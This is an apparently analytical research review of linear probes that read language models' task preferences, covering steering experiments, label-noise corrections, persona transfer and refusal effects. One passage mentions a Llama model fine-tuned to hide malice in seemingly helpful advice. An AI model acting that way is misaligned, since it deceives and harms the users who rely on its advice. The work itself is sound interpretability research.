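A fixed property of a task can't explain a probe score that changes while the task stays the same. The earlier report tested this with its prompts about cheese and seven other subjects, each in a version that expressed a liking and one that expressed a dislike. For each task, it compared two changes:

change in choice = P(choosing the task with the prompt) − P(choosing it without)

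change in score = probe score with the prompt − probe score without

If the prompt doesn't change how the task's length or wording affects the score, that effect appears in both terms of the second line and cancels out. The two changes had a correlation of 0.95 for tasks about the subject in the prompt and 0.65 over all tasks. The higher figure is probably due in part to an easy contrast, because half of the prompts should make the subject more attractive and the other half less. When the prompt's subject appeared in an unrelated kind of work, as in a maths problem about cheese, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test.

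A finer test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either an interest or an aversion. The probe scored 50 tasks under both versions. A probe that responded only to the tasks would have given the same scores each time. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched the changed sentence had the largest difference in score, and in the other four it came second to a similar task.

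These tests rule out a reaction to fixed features of the task, but Gilg and colleagues point out that the surrounding text changes too. The probe's score for a task might rise because the prompt contains warm language about the task's subject. Merely mentioning the subject wouldn't be enough, since stated dislikes lower the score, but the probe might be responding to tone in general.

They address this by giving the embedding model the same conversations. The test uses 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and subtracts the harmless request's score from the harmful one's. With no persona prompt, the average difference was −4.52 for Gemma's probe and −3.23 for the embedding probe. Under a prompt describing an evil character, Gemma's difference rose to +1.15 and the embedding's to −1.01. So a general description of the conversation, at least as this embedding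 encodes it, wasn't enough to reverse the ranking.

The only clear reversal was in Gemma, when the researchers read the activations at the end of a reply they had written for the model. At the end of the user's turn, and in Qwen, the difference moved towards zero without changing sign. When the prompt told the model to lie, the embedding probe did reverse its scores for true and false statements.

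### Steering the choice

Changing the activations along a direction is the most direct test of whether that direction affects choices. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, adding the probe's weight vector to the activations over one task's text and subtracting it over the other's. Varying the sign and strength of this steering moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, so their estimate of the effect's exact size is exploratory, but that choice could hardly account for a change this large.

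The earlier report found a much weaker effect, about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model's choice was already uncertain. One likely reason is that its probe came from layer 31, while steering works best between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at layer 23.

Steering along the probe's direction changed Gemma's choices, so the direction influences what the model does and doesn't merely correlate with preference. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee such an influence. Steering Qwen along its probe's direction produced no comparable change, even though its probe had the higher correlation, 0.943 compared with 0.867 for Gemma's. The Qwen test was only a pilot, and Qwen activates only some parts of its network for each token, which may make it respond differently to steering at a single layer. Either way, nobody could have told from the correlations which probe would control choices.

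Gemma's choices don't depend on the direction alone, either. When the researchers removed it from the activations at every token, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model can use other directions that carry the same information. Removing random directions was an equally small change and did alter some choices, which counts against another explanation they consider, that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter.

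Steering the forced choices can't show that the labels are valid, because if a reaction to length sways those choices, adding a direction that encodes length would shift them too. Evidence from outside the forced choice is more useful. In the earlier report, Gemma rated 200 tasks one at a time, with no second task to choose or to compare in length. Steering along the probe's direction at the start of the model's turn shifted its ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". The effect was clear in two of the three answer formats. This makes it unlikely that the direction encodes only a quirk of choosing between two options.

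## Comparing probe scores across models, personas and topics

Researchers often draw conclusions from the difference between two probe scores. If the scores come from different sets of labels, part of the difference may be due to the labels. Suppose that two probes both have a correlation of 0.90 with the repeatable part of the utilities they predict, but one set of test labels is more reliable than the other:

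reliability 0.95: expected score = 0.90 × √0.95 = 0.88

reliability 0.70: expected score = 0.90 × √0.70 = 0.75

Two probes tested on the same labels don't have this problem, because noise lowers both scores by the same factor. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* makes this comparison between Gemma and its pre-trained version for each topic. Gemma's scores were furthest above the pre-trained version's on safety-related topics, maths and coding. Label noise can't explain these gaps, because noise in a topic's labels would have shrunk the gap on that topic.

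Gemma and Qwen have separate labels, so their scores of 0.867 and 0.943 are harder to compare. If Qwen's labels were perfectly reliable, label noise alone would explain the difference only if Gemma's had a reliability of about 0.85. If Qwen's labels were less reliable, Gemma's would have to be even less reliable than that. The earlier repeat runs had a reliability of 0.94, so label noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

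### Model size

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes' choice accuracy was near chance for smaller models and rose with size, approaching the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. The researchers take this as evidence that representations of utility emerge in larger models.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that small models might represent an assistant's preferences from the start, but that forced choices extract mostly noise from them. Another replied that this is wrong because probe accuracy also rises with model size. But probe accuracy isn't independent evidence, because the researchers train and test the probes on the same kind of choices. If a small model's choices are noisy, its probe will score badly whatever its activations contain.

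Smaller models choose less consistently. Mazeika and colleagues report that average confidence rises with model size and that order effects become rarer. Their confidence measure makes inconsistent models look more consistent than they are. A simulated model that answered at random had an average confidence of 58.7%, because the more frequent of two equally likely answers makes up about 59% of 20 answers on average.

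The next table shows how much this could matter. It assumes normally distributed utilities, a common noise variance and random test pairs. Each pair is scored against the majority of 20 answers, and ties count as half right.

| | Inconsistent model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true utilities | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Choice accuracy of a perfect probe | 81% | 96% |
| Choice accuracy of a probe with a true correlation of 0.90 | 77% | 85% |
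| Ceiling on r with 15 answers per item | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Ceiling on r with 720 answers per item | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Equally good probes differ by 8 percentage points in choice accuracy. Correlation with fitted utilities would be a fairer comparison, but only if each item has enough answers.

The directly fitted utilities are tested on the same noisy choices as the probe. With about 720 answers per outcome, they should also have little sampling error, so their accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling on the probe's accuracy. If a small model's fitted utilities predicted 75% of its choices and its probe predicted 52%, noise in the test choices couldn't explain the probe's failure. If both were near 50%, there would be no measurable preferences for the probe to find. The probe's accuracy approaches that of the fitted utilities only as model size increases, so there must be a gap between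 the two in smaller models. A lower ceiling therefore probably doesn't fully explain why probes are less accurate in those models.

In the largest model, the probe could match the fitted utilities closely by memorizing them, unless it was trained with a strong penalty, because the activation vectors have 8,192 entries and there are only 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues describe testing on held-out pairs, but both outcomes in such a pair can also appear in training pairs. Memorization can't easily explain the trend with model size, though, because the smallest model's vectors also have more entries than there are outcomes. Testing the probe on outcomes that appear in no training pair would show whether it relies on memorization.

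Another objection in the same discussion was that a larger model offers more probes to pick from. Picking the layer with the best test score contributes little to this advantage. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16, but the extra choice would add less than one standard error to the best score, even if the layers' errors were independent. The larger model's longer activation vectors may matter more, since they can contain more detail about any text. The commenter wanted evidence that probes for preferences improve with model size faster than probes for other properties.

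A more direct test would keep the labels the same and change only the activations, by predicting the 70-billion-parameter model's choices from each model's activations. A reader of the earlier report proposed a similar test, in which probes on two models' activations predict both models' preferences. If the small model's activations predicted the large model's choices well, the small model's low score on its own choices would be due to those choices rather than its activations. This wouldn't show that the small model shares the large model's preferences, because activations that describe the outcomes well might be enough to predict the large model's choices.

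### Training on choices or on utilities

Probes trained directly on choices predate both main studies. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, used a linear probe with the Bradley-Terry model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w·(activations for x − activations for y)

Researchers asked models which of two actions, emotions or numbers was more positive, then applied the trained probes to comparisons that the models refused to make, such as those between nationalities. The probe for Mistral, for example, scored Europe above Africa.

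Their results also show how hard it is to compare models whose labels come from different sources. Seven models were labeled with their own answers, while the labels for the other six came from people who sorted the words into positive and negative, or from the true order of the numbers. The published accuracies for emotions average 90.7% for the first group and 97.5% for the second. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, scored 100%, while Llama 2, with 70 billion, scored 98.2%. Clean human labels probably explain part of the gap between the groups, since a model's own answers can include mistakes and position bias. They can't be the only factor, because the groups contain different models and the pattern reverses for numbers.

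Researchers still train probes on differences between activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses such probes to separate chosen from rejected replies, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses them to rank candidate answers. The second paper's probe, like Kirin's, has no constant term, which prevents it from favouring a position if each vector comes from a separate text. Tang and colleagues took both vectors from one question, so their vectors could contain information about position.

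Training on choices handles uneven data better than regressing on fitted utilities. Suppose a probe has to estimate the average utility of 100 similar tasks, 90 with a standard error of 0.32 and 10 with a standard error of 2.1. If all the labels count equally, the ten imprecise ones produce 83% of the error variance, and the average has a standard error of 0.073. The best weights would reduce this to 0.034. A probe trained on choices comes close to these weights because a win barely changes the probe if it already scores the winner far above the loser. Training on choices also doesn't require a finite label for a task that won every comparison, and the researcher can add a term for position to the same formula.

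The main drawback of training a probe directly on choices is that individual items have no labels, so a researcher can't calculate a correlation or a reliability without fitting utilities as well. Training also takes more computation. With 15 comparisons for each of 10,000 tasks, there are 75,000 choices to fit instead of 10,000 utilities, and the fit has to be repeated for every layer and penalty. The probes of Mazeika and colleagues also predict a variance for each outcome. This changes how strongly each choice affects training, but the predicted favourite in a pair depends only on the two means. A researcher can get most of the benefits of both methods by training a probe on choices and testing it against utilities from a separate measurement run.

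### Personas and the baseline

Each persona has its own true utilities, so Gilg and colleagues fit a separate set of labels for each. They then test whether a probe trained on the default Assistant predicts another persona's utilities from activations recorded under that persona's prompt. A high correlation could mean only that the persona resembles the Assistant, so they use the correlation between the two sets of fitted utilities as a baseline. The probe beat the baseline for all six personas. Probes trained on the other personas also beat their baselines, in every combination of training and test persona.

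Label noise affects the two sides of this comparison differently. Let t₁ and t₂ be the repeatable parts of the Assistant's and the persona's utilities, R₁ and R₂ the reliabilities of their labels, and g the probe's predictions under the persona prompt. Then

baseline = r(t₁, t₂) · √(R₁ · R₂)

probe's score = r(g, t₂) · √R₂

Noise in the persona's labels lowers the probe's score and the baseline by the same factor. Noise in the Assistant's labels lowers only the baseline, which gives the probe an unfair advantage. With a reliability of 0.94, this advantage is about 3%, so a baseline of 0.50 would have been 0.52 with perfect Assistant labels.

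The probe's own errors usually work against it. Consider a probe that ignores the persona, and whose errors are unrelated to the persona's preferences. Its correlation with t₂ is r(g, t₁) · r(t₁, t₂), so

probe's score / baseline = r(g, t₁) / √R₁

Gemma's reliability is 0.94, so this ratio is 0.89/0.97, or 0.92. Such a probe would score 8% closer to zero than the baseline, even after the advantage from noise.

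The most striking result is for the evil persona, where the baseline was −0.146 and the probe scored +0.243. Correcting for noise in both sets of labels would only change the baseline to −0.155. Independent noise moves a correlation towards zero but can't reverse its expected sign. With 1,000 test tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance isn't a plausible explanation for the difference in sign either.

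It is less certain that the probe responded to the persona. A probe that predicted only the Assistant's preferences could exceed the baseline, which Gilg and colleagues describe as the limit for such a probe. Suppose both personas like clear instructions but have opposite attitudes to harm. A probe that captured the liking for clear instructions better than the attitude to harm could correlate positively with both sets of utilities, even though the two sets correlate negatively with each other. From the correlations alone, a probe that gave each task the same score under both personas could reach 0.37 for the evil persona while still scoring 0.867 for the Assistant. This extreme is unlikely, because the probe's errors about the Assistant would have to match the evil persona's preferences.

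A better control would score the same tasks without the persona prompt and correlate those scores with the persona's utilities. Both correlations would use the same labels and probe weights, so any difference between them would come from the activations.

The result also depends on measurement details. The earlier report tested a persona with the same name and a very similar description, and its default probe scored −0.16. Label noise can't explain a change from −0.16 to +0.243. The two studies used different tasks and read activations at different, though neighbouring, layers and tokens, and any of these differences might matter.

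Noise may also help explain why, of the seven personas in the later study, the contrarian's probe was the worst at predicting its own persona's utilities but the best, on average, at predicting those of the others. The contrarian's prompt tells it to reject whichever task most people would pick, so its opinion of a task depends on the alternative, and a single scale may fit its choices badly. That would lower the probe's score on contrarian labels. It would lower the probe's scores on other personas' labels less, because errors in training labels partly average out.

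Something besides label noise probably contributes to such asymmetries. For a typical pair of personas, transfer scored 0.19 higher in one direction than in the other, with an average of about 0.44. If the two probes were equally good and noise alone caused that gap, one persona's labels would need a reliability of about 0.39 when the other's had 0.94. Repeating the contrarian's measurement would show whether its labels are close to that noisy.

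### A persona in the weights

Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave as a sadist. A probe trained on this model's activations predicted the model's utilities with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.94 for the default model. Transfer between the two models was close to zero. The default model's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on the default model's utilities.

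The researchers suggest that the sadist's own probe scored lower partly because the test set was smaller and because refusals added noise to the fitted utilities. A smaller test set makes the score less precise but doesn't lower it on average. For noise alone to explain the lower score of a probe as good as the default one, the sadist's labels would need a reliability of about 0.54, assuming the default labels had a reliability of 0.94. That seems too low for a model that refused only 4% of the time when the researchers checked its choices, unless the refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of task.

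Label noise can't explain the lack of transfer. A score of 0.71 implies a reliability of at least 0.50, so correcting the −0.10 for noise would move it to −0.14 at most. The +0.05 would hardly change, because it is measured against the default model's labels, which are more reliable.

These numbers also need a baseline. The fine-tuned model roughly reversed the default order of topics, with harmful requests near the top and maths at the bottom. A probe that mirrored the Assistant would probably have scored well below zero, so −0.10 may be better than it looks. Nor does putting a persona in the weights always prevent transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default probe beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters they tested. For a further version, trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, the baseline was −0.14 and the probe scored 0.25. (The probe scores come from the best layer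 for each character, a choice that the baseline doesn't have.)

### Refusals and safety topics

A single model can also have better labels for some topics than for others. The GPT-OSS-120B probe may be an example. It scored poorly on safety-related topics, and the earlier report attributes this to noise from refusals. The model refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal topics, and 26% on attempts to manipulate a model.

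Losing a third of the answers at random would not be enough to explain the poor scores. If the labels start with a reliability of 0.94, losing 35% of the answers lowers their reliability to 0.91 and the ceiling on probe scores from 0.97 to 0.95. To explain the poor scores, the refusals would have to fall on the comparisons that matter most, or change the results of those that remain.

Active selection makes the first of these plausible, because it often pairs one harmful request with another, and a model may well refuse to do either, even though those comparisons would be the best for ranking harmful requests. The remaining comparisons are with much more popular tasks, which nearly always win. Suppose that true utilities within the topic have a standard deviation of 0.7. Fifteen answers would give a standard error of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.91 within the topic if the tasks were closely matched,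 but a standard error of 0.71 and a ceiling of 0.70 if the harmful requests were compared with tasks 2 units better.

The utilities also depend on how the fit treats refusals. Suppose that two tasks would each win 10% of the time if the model always chose, but that it refuses in 10% of the comparisons for one and 60% for the other. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each side, the win rates become 14% and 34%, and the fitted utilities differ by 0.67 even though the model dislikes the tasks equally. If the same requests provoke refusals every time, however, this error is systematic, so it wouldn't explain why the probe did better on safety topics when it was trained without them.

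Large random errors, such as extreme labels for tasks that lose every readable comparison, fit that pattern better, but they must outweigh whatever the probe gains from information about the topic. The pattern is also meaningful only if both scores come from the same test tasks and labels.

Several experiments could test the explanation:

- Repeat the measurement and calculate reliability within each topic. It should be much lower for the topics with many refusals.
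- Collect more comparisons until every task has the same number of readable answers. The probe's score on safety topics should rise.
- Delete a third of the answers for a harmless topic, mostly from close pairs, and refit its utilities. The score for that topic should fall.
- Refit GPT-OSS-120B's utilities without harmful requests. When Gilg and colleagues did this for Gemma by leaving out BailBench, neither the other labels nor the probe changed much.

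If repeated runs agreed well within the safety topics, random noise from refusals would not explain the probe's low scores there, and the probe might be failing to capture what determines those preferences.

### A ceiling for each group

Researchers who compare models, personas or topics should estimate a separate ceiling for each group. Repeating the measurement for 200 tasks, with 15 comparisons each, takes 3,000 answers per group. They can then report the raw score, the reliability and the corrected score side by side. If the score is choice accuracy, they should also report how well each group's fitted utilities predict the same test choices.

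Comparisons between topics have to use reliability estimated within each topic, because the figure for the whole pool would usually be too high. Each topic may also have too few test tasks for a precise comparison. If 1,000 test tasks are spread evenly over 14 topics, each topic has about 71, and a correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. Two topics could then differ by 0.12 by chance, even if their labels were equally reliable.
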